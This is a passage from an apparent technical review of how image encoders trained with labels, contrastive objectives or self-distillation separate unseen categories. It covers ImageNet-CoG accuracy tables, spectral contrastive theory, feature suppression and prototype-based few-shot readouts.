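Yang and colleagues found the same structure in DenseNet-121 as in ResNet-18, but not in VGG, an older design without the shortcut connections that the other two have. In VGG, planes were about as close to dogs as to other planes, even early in training, and the researchers could not explain why. They judged VGG by average distances and did not report a readout, which might have found a smaller difference. Still, the VGG result makes it hard to argue that varied images are enough to keep merged categories apart. Sohoni and colleagues also found that the choice of architecture could greatly change how well they recovered hidden categories.

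Yang's group also trained ResNet-18 with nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and some produced clearer structure than others. They left the reasons for later work.

In the largest recent test, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025, *BioCLIP 2*) trained a vision transformer on 214 million images of living things, mainly to match each image with its species name and the broader groups the species belongs to. The labels did not record sex or life stage, but males and females, and young and adults, remained distinct within a species. They also became easier to separate as the researchers added training data.

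The differences within a species were mostly perpendicular to the differences between species, like the second coordinate in the example of cats and dogs. The model scores an image by comparing its representation with that of each species name. A shift perpendicular to all the names being compared barely changes the scores, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove it. Gu and colleagues prove that, once species are well separated, their objective prioritizes turning the variation within a species toward such directions over shrinking it.

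The labels may already require the model to learn some of this variation. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes share a species name but look almost nothing alike, so the label works much like "airplane or dog", and the model has to recognise both forms. Telling males from females is a stricter test in species where the sexes look alike. Papyan and colleagues produced collapse by training longer on the same images, not by adding new ones, so the model's success with more data doesn't show that these distinctions would survive hundreds of passes through a small, fixed collection.

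## How separability changes with distance from the training categories

If a model's only training labels are "animal" and "vehicle", they cover cats and dogs but not mushrooms or violins. If training teaches general features, readouts should get gradually worse as categories become less like the training ones, because features for fur and wheels stop being useful and only those for edges, textures and simple shapes still help. If training discards what the labels don't need, encoders trained on labels should do worse outside their label set than encoders trained without labels. If the readout supplies the concept, distance from the training categories should matter little, provided every readout gets the same number of labelled images.

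### Measuring distance in WordNet

The most systematic test is ImageNet-CoG (short for "concept generalization"), the benchmark that Sariyildiz and colleagues built from their 5,146 unseen categories. They ranked these categories by Lin similarity, which compares two categories a and b by their positions in the WordNet hierarchy:

sim(a, b) = 2·IC(s) / (IC(a) + IC(b))

Here s is the narrowest category that includes both a and b. The information content of a category c is IC(c) = −log p(c), where p(c) is the share of all the categories in the hierarchy that fall under c. Categories a and b are similar if s is narrow.

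Suppose that a hierarchy has 10,000 categories, of which 10 fall under "cat" and 1,000 under "animal". With logarithms to base 10, a single breed or species has an information content of 4, "cat" has 3 and "animal" has 1. The similarity of tiger cats and Manx cats, joined by "cat", is 2·3/(4 + 4) = 0.75. The similarity of tiger cats and trout, joined only by "animal", is 2·1/(4 + 4) = 0.25. (Any other base would give the same ratios.)

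An unseen category's similarity to ImageNet-1K is its highest similarity to any of the 1,000 labels. For example, the score for trout would depend on the fish among the labels, not on tiger cats. Sariyildiz and colleagues sorted the unseen categories by this score and divided them into five levels of 1,000 categories each, leaving out 146 in gaps between levels. Level 1 is the most similar to ImageNet-1K and Level 5 is the least similar.

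### Accuracy at each level

The researchers tested 31 published models, 27 of them trained only on ImageNet-1K images. They froze each encoder, scaled its representations to the same length and fitted a separate logistic regression for ImageNet-1K and for each level. Each level had about 1.1 million training images, nearly as many as ImageNet-1K. Repeating the fitting five times usually changed the accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. However, the researchers tested only one encoder per method, so differences of about a point between methods may be due to chance in the encoder's training.

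The table shows accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 trained on labels in the ordinary way, for the best model at each level, and for two models that did well only on ImageNet-1K:

| Model | ImageNet-1K | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on labels | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 59.0 | 58.1 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, DINO (no labels) | 74.8 | 71.1 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
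| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.3 | 64.8 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 52.9 | 45.8 |
| DeiT-S, small transformer | 79.6 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 59.1 | 57.9 | 51.5 |
| DeiT-B distilled, large transformer | 84.2 | 73.7 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-50, a billion web images, then labels | 81.5 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 56.7 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 73.4 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 56.7 |

Accuracy fell with distance for nearly every model, though CLIP's rose by half a point between Levels 3 and 4. The readouts had almost the same number of labelled images at every level, so their capacity can't explain the fall. At Level 5 the ordinary ResNet-50 still got 52.0 per cent right, far above chance. None of the 31 models was an untrained baseline, so we don't know how much of that accuracy came from training. The untrained AlexNet did far worse than this on the ImageNet categories, so the architecture and readout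 are unlikely to have produced the ResNet-50's result by themselves.

Ten of the models were ResNet-50s trained without labels. All ten did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, but six did better at all five levels. DINO, which trains an encoder to give similar outputs for different crops of an image, scored 1.0 point below the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, but 3.2 points above it at Level 1 and 5.6 above it at Level 5. It narrowly beat even the large transformer at Level 5, although the transformer has over three times as many parameters and used larger images. Sariyildiz and colleagues suggest that ignoring changes such as cropping also helps with unseen categories.

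Label-mixing methods, by contrast, raised accuracy on the training categories but lowered it on more distant ones. CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph into another and mixes their labels in proportion, gained 2.5 points on ImageNet-1K but lost 3.1 at Level 1 and 6.2 at Level 5. Mixup, which blends two whole photographs, gained 1.5 points on ImageNet-1K but lost 4.7 at Level 5. Like the alternative objectives that Kornblith's group tested, these methods seem to fit the encoder more closely to the training categories.

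These gaps may overstate the effect of distance, because errors become more common at every step and even a constant proportional advantage would grow when measured in points. DINO made 4 per cent more errors than the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, 10 per cent fewer at Level 1 and 12 per cent fewer at Level 5. CutMix made 10 per cent fewer errors than the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, 10 per cent more at Level 1 and 13 per cent more at Level 5. Measured this way, the differences between training methods depended mostly on whether a category had been a training label, and changed little with distance after Level 1. This supports the view that training on labels discards differences that aren't needed to predict the labels, although the amount discarded was modest.

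### Readouts with 2 to 128 examples

The researchers also fitted readouts with only a few labelled images per category. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the ordinary ResNet-50 and DINO:

| Level | Training | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels | 34.4 | 42.4 | 48.3 | 53.2 | 56.7 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 67.9 |
| 1 | DINO | 27.9 | 36.7 | 44.5 | 51.3 | 56.2 | 60.4 | 63.9 | 71.1 |
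| 3 | Labels | 23.9 | 30.7 | 37.0 | 42.0 | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.9 | 59.0 |
| 3 | DINO | 21.9 | 29.4 | 36.6 | 42.9 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 55.8 | 63.2 |
| 5 | Labels | 17.6 | 23.4 | 29.2 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 41.5 | 44.4 | 52.0 |
| 5 | DINO | 18.6 | 25.3 | 32.3 | 38.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 57.6 |

The farther the categories were from the training categories, the fewer examples DINO needed to overtake the network trained on labels. It needed 64 per category at Level 1 and 16 at Level 3, and at Level 5 it was slightly ahead with one. With one example per category, the label-trained network led by 21.4 points on ImageNet-1K, 6.1 at Level 1 and 2.0 at Level 3, and trailed by 0.4 at Level 5. Label training probably helps when examples are few because it draws similar images together, so that one or two examples represent a nearby category well. With hundreds of examples, the readout can also use finer differences,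 and DINO seems to have kept more of them.

The few-example results also cast doubt on Sariyildiz and colleagues' conclusion that small transformers such as DeiT-S and T2T-ViT overfit to the training categories. These two models have slightly fewer parameters than ResNet-50. They beat it by 3.8 and 5.5 points on ImageNet-1K but fell just behind it at Level 5. However, with 2 to 128 examples per category, DeiT-S was still 1.2 to 1.8 points ahead at Level 5, and it fell behind only when the readout used all the images. DeiT-S produces 384 numbers per image and ResNet-50 produces 2,048, so the DeiT-S readout has less than a fifth as many weights. With plenty of labelled images, ResNet-50's larger readout may be able to learn more and so supply part of the concept itself.

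### What else could explain the fall

WordNet groups categories by meaning, which doesn't always match appearance. It puts dolphins closer to dogs than to sharks because dolphins and dogs are mammals. Lin similarity also depends on how thoroughly WordNet covers a subject. In the example above, two breeds joined by a category of 10 members had a similarity of 0.75. If that category had 100 members, their similarity would be 2·2/8 = 0.5, even if the animals looked just as alike.

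To see how much the measure of similarity matters, Sariyildiz and colleagues re-ranked the same 5,000 categories using a language model's word vectors for their names and descriptions. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored much higher on the resulting levels than on the WordNet levels, especially Levels 3 to 5. The researchers take this as a sign that WordNet captures similarity better. That may be right, but the WordNet levels could also be harder because they group categories that are difficult for some other reason, such as many plants that look alike.

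They tested for such differences in difficulty by retraining the whole ResNet-50 on each level. Readouts from the frozen encoder fell further behind the retrained networks as distance grew. If distant categories were harder only because they look alike, we might expect both to decline together. The widening gap is therefore fairly good evidence that the frozen representations are less suitable for distant categories, but it isn't conclusive, because retraining might help more with any difficult categories, near or far.

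Objects from some "unseen" categories may have appeared, unlabelled, in the training photographs. To check, the researchers ran classifiers trained on unseen categories on ImageNet-1K's validation photographs, and ran classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K on Level 5's photographs. About 2.7 per cent of the images received a prediction with over 99 per cent confidence, and several of these showed an object that the image's label didn't name. The researchers judge the problem too small to affect their findings. But a search limited to such confident predictions would miss small or partly hidden objects, and 2.7 per cent of ImageNet-1K's training set would be about 35,000 photographs. An encoder trained without labels may also learn more from these unlabelled objects than one trained with labels, since its objective doesn't favour the labelled object.

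### Better training with labels

The ordinary ResNet-50 was a weak representative of label training. DINO differed from it in two ways besides training without labels. It trained on many small crops of each image, and it put a projector (a few extra layers) between the encoder and the loss. Researchers discard the projector after training.

Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022), in *No Reason for No Supervision*, added both to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K's labels. They fitted linear readouts for the five ImageNet-CoG levels and eight smaller collections, including satellite pictures of land use. They then averaged the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy of p, across these 13 sets of categories. A log-odds of zero corresponds to 50 per cent accuracy.

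| Training | ImageNet-1K accuracy | Average log-odds on the 13 sets |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 76.6 | 0.10 |
| With small crops | 79.7 | 0.25 |
| With small crops and a one-layer projector | 79.8 | 1.15 |
| With small crops and a three-layer projector | 77.5 | 1.33 |

The gain was as large as it was partly because the researchers started from cosine softmax, which had given some of the least useful representations in Kornblith's comparison. But many of their networks also beat DINO on average over the 13 sets and did much better on ImageNet-1K. The advantage that label-free ResNet-50s had in ImageNet-CoG was therefore not an inevitable result of training the others on labels. However, a network with a higher average may still do worse at some levels, and the deeper projectors improved transfer but lowered ImageNet-1K accuracy.

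The projector probably works because researchers throw away the layers nearest the loss, which are under the most pressure to keep only the label. Consistent with this, adding a projector left images with the same ImageNet label further apart in the encoder's output. Training may well discard information that isn't needed to predict the labels, but mostly in late layers that a readout can avoid. Kornblith's layer-by-layer comparison also suggested this.

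### Medical, microscope and satellite images

All the images in ImageNet-CoG are ordinary photographs, so only the categories change. Scientific and medical pictures also differ in how they are made and in what distinguishes one category from another. Most recent studies of such pictures compare encoders that differ in both their training images and their use of labels, so they are better evidence about the limits of transfer than about the effect of labels.

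In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) fitted readouts on 46 frozen models for nine wildlife and plant tasks, using pictures from camera traps, drones, museum collections and microscopes. A model's ImageNet accuracy explained only 34 per cent of the variation in its average score on these tasks. Among models with over 75 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two was 0.42 (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 0.65). Stevens estimates that in about 30 per cent of pairs of models, the one with the better ImageNet score does worse on these tasks. His formula, ½(1 − ρ), is exact for Kendall's rank correlation, but he used Spearman's, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

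His results for BioCLIP 2, the model that Gu and colleagues trained on species names, show how much the labels can matter. The scores below are out of 100. The comparison is with SigLIP 2, a larger model trained to match web images with text:

| Task | BioCLIP 2 | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant species in dried specimens | 73.1 | 65.2 |
| Fungus species | 51.0 | 39.0 |
| Mammal behaviour in web videos | 46.4 | 73.9 |

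BioCLIP 2 was better at recognising species, even in pressed museum specimens, which look quite unlike living plants. But it was much worse at recognising behaviour, which its labels don't cover. We can't attribute this to the labels alone, because web images and their captions probably show more kinds of behaviour than BioCLIP 2's training images do.

Every model did badly on microscope pictures of plankton, with a best score of 4.2 compared with 2.1 for guessing. Stevens lists no published result for this task, so it is unclear whether the encoders lack the necessary information or the task is extremely hard in this form. Other microscope images can be easier. In *μ-Bench* (2024), logistic regressions fitted on the 384 numbers per image from a small DINOv2 encoder averaged 86 per cent accuracy over a range of microscopy tasks. Results ran from 51 per cent for stages of cell division to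 100 per cent for synthetic white blood cells.

Medical images give similarly uneven results. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) tested DINOv3 encoders, which were trained without labels on everyday images. With a linear readout, DINOv3 beat BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images, on one collection of chest X-rays and came close on another. On microscope slides of tissue, DINOv3 did only about as well as a generic ResNet-50 and much worse than models trained on such slides, even though the classifier there was more flexible than a linear readout. Overall distance from everyday photographs can't explain the difference, since X-rays and tissue slides are both very unlike them. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* attributes the weaker results on slides to the fine textures that matter in tissue.

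Good results on standard medical collections may also overstate how well a model performs. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) warns that carefully prepared test images can hide weaknesses that would appear in hospitals. In its experiment, a linear readout scored 59.5 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50, the lowest of the adaptation methods tested.

*Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (2026) notes that earlier medical studies mostly used encoders trained on everyday photographs. It instead uses pictures of the retina to test encoders trained on satellite images. ImageNet scores alone don't show which label-free method transfers best. *VISReg* (2026) describes a method that was less accurate than some rivals on familiar kinds of image but better on textures, and also tests it on X-rays, galaxies and aerial photographs.

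*Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) compares encoders trained with and without labels on microscope images of cells. The label-free encoders handled test images from a different source better than a label-trained one did. This resembles the ImageNet-CoG result, but the label-free encoders had trained on a larger collection, since the label-trained model could use only the annotated part. On tasks that involved locating proteins within cells, a label-free encoder that processed each colour channel separately did worse than the models trained on labels. Those tasks depend on comparing positions across channels, which that encoder had no direct way to learn.

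## What models trained on image similarity separate without labels

In the ImageNet-CoG comparison, a ResNet-50 trained without labels using DINO separated unseen categories better than an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with labels. Its training recorded only which crops came from the same photograph, not which photographs showed the same kind of object. The training objectives help explain how categories still emerged.

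### Contrastive training

SimCLR, a contrastive method from 2020, repeats these steps:

1. Make two altered views of each of the n images in a batch, for example by cropping the image at random and shifting its colours. This gives 2n views.
2. Pass each view through the encoder and then through a projector, which outputs a list of numbers z.
3. Compute the cosine similarity s between each view's z and that of every other view.
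4. Turn the similarities into probabilities with softmax, and adjust the weights to give more probability to the other view of the same image.

For a view i whose partner is j, Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, write the loss as

−log [ exp(s(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

where τ is a temperature. Suppose that the batch has two images, that τ is 0.5, and that a view has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and 0.2 with both views of the other image. The partner then gets a probability of 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. If training pushes the other image's views away to a similarity of −0.2, the probability rises to 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24.

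Contrastive training without labels pulls together the representations of two views of the same photograph and pushes apart those of different photographs, so it separates a cat from other cats as well as from lorries. Supervised contrastive training uses almost the same formula, but it also pulls together different photographs with the same label, such as "cat".

The form of this push seems to matter little. Chen, Luo and Li replaced it with loss terms that spread the representations in other ways, such as uniformly through a cube. With a three-layer projector, linear readouts for ImageNet were about equally accurate for all versions. The number of other images in the batch also had little effect. After 800 passes through the images, accuracy was 71.0 per cent with batches of 512 and 71.3 per cent with batches of 2,048.

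### Self-distillation

DINO doesn't push images apart in pairs. It trains one network, the student, to match the output of a second network, the teacher, which has the same architecture. The teacher receives a large crop of an image, and the student receives a different crop, often a small one. Each network gives scores to a long list of outputs, about 256,000 in DINOv3, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is

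−Σ_k p_teacher(k) · log p_student(k)

This is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary classification, except that the targets come from the teacher and the outputs have no predefined meaning. To match the teacher, the student may have to give a crop of a cat's ear the same output that the teacher gives the whole cat.

The training program changes only the student by gradient descent. After each step it moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's:

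teacher ← m · teacher + (1 − m) · student

with m just below 1. The teacher is therefore an average of recent students, which makes its targets steadier.

Both networks could match perfectly by giving the same output for every image. To prevent this in DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues spread out the representations and balance the teacher's outputs across each batch, so that the images don't all get the same output. They also hide some patches of the image from the student and train it to predict the teacher's output for those patches.

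### A graph of altered images

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives the main explanation for why categories emerge. It describes a graph whose points are all the altered views that any photograph could produce, including photographs outside the training set. A link joins two views if a single photograph could produce both, and its weight is the probability of drawing that pair.

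Photographs of two French bulldogs may look so different that they share no view, but a chain of other French bulldog photographs, each similar enough to the next to share one, can connect them. Photographs of a husky and a Birman cat almost never share a view, so there are very few links between dogs and cats. Photographs in the same category are therefore densely linked to each other, with few links to other categories.

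HaoChen's group analyse a slightly different contrastive loss, in which x and x⁺ are views of one image and x⁻ is an unrelated view:

L(f) = −2 · average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

A small example shows how minimising it recovers the regions. Suppose that 45 per cent of photographs show a cat and 45 per cent show a dog, and that each crop contains either the animal's head or its body, with equal probability. Another 5 per cent show a cat's head beside a dog's head, and the last 5 per cent show a cat's body beside a dog's body. Each crop of these shows one of the two animals, again with equal probability. If all cats' heads look alike, and so on, there are only four views. Given one crop, these are the probabilities for a second crop of the same photograph:

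| First crop | Cat's head | Cat's body | Dog's head | Dog's body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's head | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Cat's body | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Dog's head | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Dog's body | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

We can give each view a value, then replace that value with the average value of the view's likely partners. If cats have +1 and dogs have −1, the average for a cat's head is 0.50 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the other three values also shrink to 0.90 of their size. If heads have +1 and bodies have −1, the values shrink to 0.10 of their size. If all four views have the same value, it stays the same, so the factor is 1.00. These patterns of values are eigenvectors of the table, and the factors are their eigenvalues.

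HaoChen and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when a representation of k numbers uses the k patterns with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. With two numbers per view, both views of cats lie at (1, 0.95) and both views of dogs at (1, −0.95), or at a rotation of these points. The loss is −1.81, compared with −1 if all four views lay at (1, 0). A linear readout can therefore separate cats from dogs without error, even though training used no labels. A third number that separated heads from bodies would lower the loss by only 0.01.

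### From clusters to a linear readout

The general theorem rests on three assumptions.

- The graph has at most m clusters. More precisely, however one divides it into m + 1 parts, at least one part has a share ρ or more of its link weight leading outside it.
- Someone who saw a single altered view could guess the image's category with an error rate of at most α.
- The encoder is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss.

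If the representation has more than 2m numbers, the error of the best linear readout is at most about α/ρ², ignoring constants and logarithms. For example, this bound is 1 per cent when α = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1.

The proof treats the category labels as another pattern of values on the graph. Linked views rarely belong to different categories, so averaging over partners hardly changes this pattern. The label pattern must therefore be close to a weighted sum of the patterns with large eigenvalues. The representation contains those patterns, so a linear readout can compute the sum.

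A category can contain several clusters. If each breed of dog is a separate cluster, a readout can either identify the breeds or group them all as dogs. Training on the label "dog", by contrast, gives every breed the same target.

Wang reaches a similar conclusion by treating each subclass as a smooth surface of d dimensions and asking how far apart two surfaces must be before a method can learn to separate them from n unlabelled images. Without altered views, the distance must be larger than about (log n/n)^(1/d). With them, the distance depends only on the d_s dimensions that the alterations leave unchanged, and it falls to about (log n/n)^(1/d_s). For a million images, with d = 10 and d_s = 4, it falls from 0.33 to 0.06, so the surfaces can be about five times closer. Wang also proves that no method can improve on these rates in general.

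Both theories assume much of what we would like to explain. Wang assumes that an alteration never changes an image's subclass, and HaoChen's group assume that few links cross between categories. These assumptions are plausible for huskies and Birman cats but less so for similar species of bird, where a crop may leave out the one marking that distinguishes them. The graph of the training photographs also cannot explain the result alone, because two photographs almost never produce the same view. As HaoChen's group point out, the encoder has to generalise from the links it was trained on to the many it never encountered.

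The loss in the theory also works in practice. On CIFAR-10, the linear readout reached 92.1 per cent, compared with 90.6 per cent for SimCLR. On ImageNet, it reached 67.0 per cent after 100 passes through the data, while four established methods reached 66.5 to 68.1 per cent. But the readout got a third of the ImageNet images wrong, which is far from the near-perfect separation that the theorem allows when α is tiny. Either the encoder was not close to the lowest loss or ImageNet's categories don't form such clean clusters.

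### Supervision without labels

In the example of heads and bodies, suppose 90 per cent of the photographs showed two heads or two bodies and only 10 per cent showed a single animal. The two eigenvalues would change places, and the same loss would give a two-number representation that separates heads from bodies but puts cats and dogs at the same point. So which concepts a similarity objective favours depends on the images and on how the researchers alter them.

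Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so an encoder could match them by colour without recognising the object. SimCLR therefore randomly changes the colours of the crops, and it learned much worse representations without this step. The changes help the encoder separate object categories, but they also train it to ignore colour differences, which matter for telling whether fruit is ripe or for distinguishing Wang's red and blue shirts.

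The choice of images is another form of supervision. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion Instagram images. They used an earlier model, DINOv2, to group these, then sampled evenly across the groups to get 1.689 billion images. They also searched the pool for images similar to those in selected datasets, and added public collections, including the full ImageNet. DINOv3 therefore trained on photographs of most of the categories that ImageNet-CoG treats as unseen.

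Replacing the raw pool with the curated mixture raised the score on plant and animal species by 17 points and the score for finding pictures of the same Paris landmark from 63.3 to 85.9. ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.8 to 87.2 per cent. Curation seems to matter most for detailed distinctions that are rare in ordinary web images.

CLIP-type models also get supervision from captions, which name some things much more often than others. Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, asked whether CLIP learns attributes such as "yellow legs" as well as names such as "California gull". Earlier work had tested this with prompts that combined a name and a description. When Zang's group kept the names but shuffled the descriptions, classification accuracy hardly changed on nine image collections. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed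 the names, so the combined prompts had worked mostly because of the names.

Zang and colleagues then looked for general descriptions that apply to many objects. They kept those that a language model considered relevant and that CLIP recognised reliably, then retrained CLIP's last layer to match images with descriptions better. They concluded from the accuracy of the resulting descriptions that CLIP does learn visual concepts. But because they selected descriptions that CLIP recognised, the result shows that CLIP learned some attributes, but not that it learned most. Their method also relies on text prompts, so a linear readout might find attributes that the method missed.

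### DINOv3 and its rivals

Siméoni and colleagues fitted linear readouts to DINOv3 and several competing models. These are accuracies in per cent. The ObjectNet column uses the readout fitted on ImageNet, tested on deliberately difficult photographs of objects:

| Model | Training | ImageNet | ObjectNet | 205 scene types | iNaturalist 2021 species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 88.4 | 79.0 | 70.0 | 89.8 |
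| DINOv2 | Images alone | 87.3 | 66.4 | 68.2 | 86.1 |
| Web-DINO | Images alone | 85.9 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 74.1 |
| Franca | Images alone | 84.8 | 54.5 | 64.6 | 70.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Images and text | 89.3 | 80.2 | 71.3 | 87.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 89.1 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 82.7 |
| AIMv2 | Images and text | 87.9 | 69.0 | 70.7 | 83.2 |

DINOv3 nearly matched the best text-trained models on objects and scenes and beat them on species. On ImageNet images with corrected labels, DINOv3 scored 90.4 per cent, compared with 90.4 for the text-trained Perception Encoder and 90.5 for SigLIP 2, which was also trained on text. Training without labels or captions can therefore make ImageNet's categories about as separable as the best text-based training does.

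Web-DINO is about as large as DINOv3, but its developers did not curate its images. It scored only 2.5 points lower than DINOv3 on ImageNet but 15.7 points lower on species. The two models differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern from the experiment with raw and curated images.

DINOv3's developers produced all these figures, so small differences call for some caution. *CanViT* (2026) independently fitted new readouts to five of the smaller DINOv3 models and matched or exceeded the developers' accuracy on ImageNet with corrected labels. The largest DINOv3 model in the table has no such independent support.

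The table has no untrained baseline, so it can't show how much the readout contributed. Chen, Luo and Li include one in a simpler test. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on handwritten digits placed at random on a blank canvas, then fitted a linear readout to name a single digit. The readout was right 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a network with random weights and 99.5 per cent for one trained on labels. SimCLR still reached 98.9 per cent when each training canvas had eight randomly placed digits instead of one. The similarity objective clearly created most of the separability in this test, although digits are much simpler than photographs.

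### Features that crowd out others

An encoder needs only the information required to match two views of the same image. If an easy feature is enough, the encoder may learn little else. Chen, Luo and Li tested this with images that contained competing features. In one dataset, they attached a random number to each photograph, written in binary as extra image channels, and gave both views the same number.

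Ten binary digits can represent 1,024 numbers. In a batch of 512 images, an encoder that read only the number could narrow the 1,023 other views down to about two on average, the partner and one more. Recognising the object as well would then help very little. Chen, Luo and Li report that a few bits of such easily learned information can suppress other features or even prevent the encoder from learning them. They also found that a large object can suppress the features of a smaller one in the same picture, so SimCLR's success with eight digits of equal size does not extend to every crowded scene.

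The loss may not show whether an encoder has missed a feature. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that, for images built from separate features, an encoder can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss whether it distinguishes a given feature or ignores it. The loss is lowest when the encoder maps views of the same image to the same point and spreads different images evenly over a sphere, and it can sometimes do this using only the other features. HaoChen's guarantee avoids the problem by using a different loss and considering only categories that follow the clusters in the graph.

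Researchers can influence which features an encoder learns. For example, if all the images being compared have the same shape, the encoder can't use shape to find the matching image and has to use colour or texture. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reviews evidence that the temperature also affects which features the encoder learns, and proposes training in stages, with each stage learning features that the earlier ones missed. It also relates the problem of missed features to CLIP, which can give very similar representations to images with different meanings.

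A model can also lose information while its ImageNet accuracy improves. During DINOv3's training, ImageNet accuracy from the whole-image representation kept rising, but a linear readout that assigned a category to each small patch of an image got worse after about 200,000 steps. In the largest model, the patch readout fell below its early level. Siméoni and colleagues largely repaired this by adding a training loss term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the model.

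### Different ways of sorting the same images

Most photographs can be sorted in several ways, and the clusters in a representation may follow only one of them. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, made a collection of computer-generated scenes, Clevr-4, to study this. Each scene has one of ten textures, ten shapes, ten colours and ten object counts, all chosen independently. The researchers grouped the representations into ten clusters with k-means and compared the clusters with each way of sorting. They used the best matching of clusters to categories, so guessing scores slightly over 10 per cent. These were the accuracies:

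| Model | Training | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 13.2 | 76.8 | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| MoCo v2 | Contrastive | 13.0 | 77.5 | 12.3 | 18.8 |
| DINO | Self-distillation | 16.0 | 86.2 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation and hidden patches | 11.6 | 98.1 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| CLIP | Captions | 12.4 | 78.7 | 12.3 | 17.9 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of images | 15.1 | 13.5 | 64.7 | 13.9 |

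DINOv2 sorted the scenes by shape almost perfectly, and its clusters had almost nothing to do with colour. Random colour changes during training may have contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP and the label-trained network also favoured shape. MAE favoured colour, probably because it is trained to restore missing pixels.

A single set of clusters can match only one of four independent ways of sorting, so DINOv2 was bound to score low on the other three. Its representation may still contain colour despite the low score, because the clusters reflect only the largest differences and a linear readout can use smaller ones.

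The preference for shape may still make other concepts harder to learn. Vaze and colleagues retrained several networks with a method that receives labels for some images from five of the ten categories and sorts all the rest. Starting from DINOv2, the method sorted 87.4 per cent of images correctly by colour and 51.3 per cent by count. A small ResNet-18 that started from random weights reached 96.7 per cent on colour and 67.6 per cent on count, although it did worse than DINOv2 on texture. The difference on count may be due to the architecture, since a vision transformer that started from MAE reached only 53.0 per cent. But that transformer scored 99.9 per cent on colour, so DINOv2's lower colour score probably comes from its earlier training.

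## Why a few labelled examples can be enough for a new category

The number of labelled examples a readout needs is evidence about the encoder. Five photographs from each of two new categories give the readout only ten labels. Countless hyperplanes in 2,048 dimensions fit all ten, and the labels don't determine which will also work on new photographs. If a boundary chosen by a very simple rule works on new photographs anyway, the encoder must already separate the two categories well. We still need to compare it with an untrained encoder to find out whether training produced that separation.

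### Prototypes

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, used one of the simplest possible rules. They averaged the representations of a category's labelled examples to get its prototype, and assigned each new image to the nearest prototype. If f is the encoder and x_1 to x_n are the examples of category k, the prototype is

c_k = (f(x_1) + … + f(x_n)) / n

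The squared distance from a new image x to the prototype is

‖f(x) − c_k‖² = ‖f(x)‖² − 2c_k·f(x) + ‖c_k‖²

The first term is the same for every category, so the nearest prototype is the one with the largest value of 2c_k·f(x) − ‖c_k‖². This is a weighted sum of the features plus an offset, so the rule is a linear readout. The averages determine the weights, so they don't need to be fitted by optimization as in logistic regression.

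Suppose that an encoder outputs two numbers per image, and that we have five photographs each of coatis (relatives of the raccoon) and numbats (small Australian marsupials):

| Category | Representations of the five examples | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Coati | (4, 1), (5, 3), (3, 2), (4, 0), (4, 4) | (4, 2) |
| Numbat | (1, −1), (0, 1), (2, 0), (1, −2), (1, 2) | (1, 0) |

A new photograph of a coati lies at (3, 1). Its squared distance is 2 from the coati prototype and 5 from the numbat prototype, so the rule classifies it correctly. If we had only one example of each animal, the coati at (5, 3) and the numbat at (2, 0), the squared distances would have been 8 and 2, and the rule would have misclassified the photograph as a numbat. Averaging five examples makes such errors less likely.

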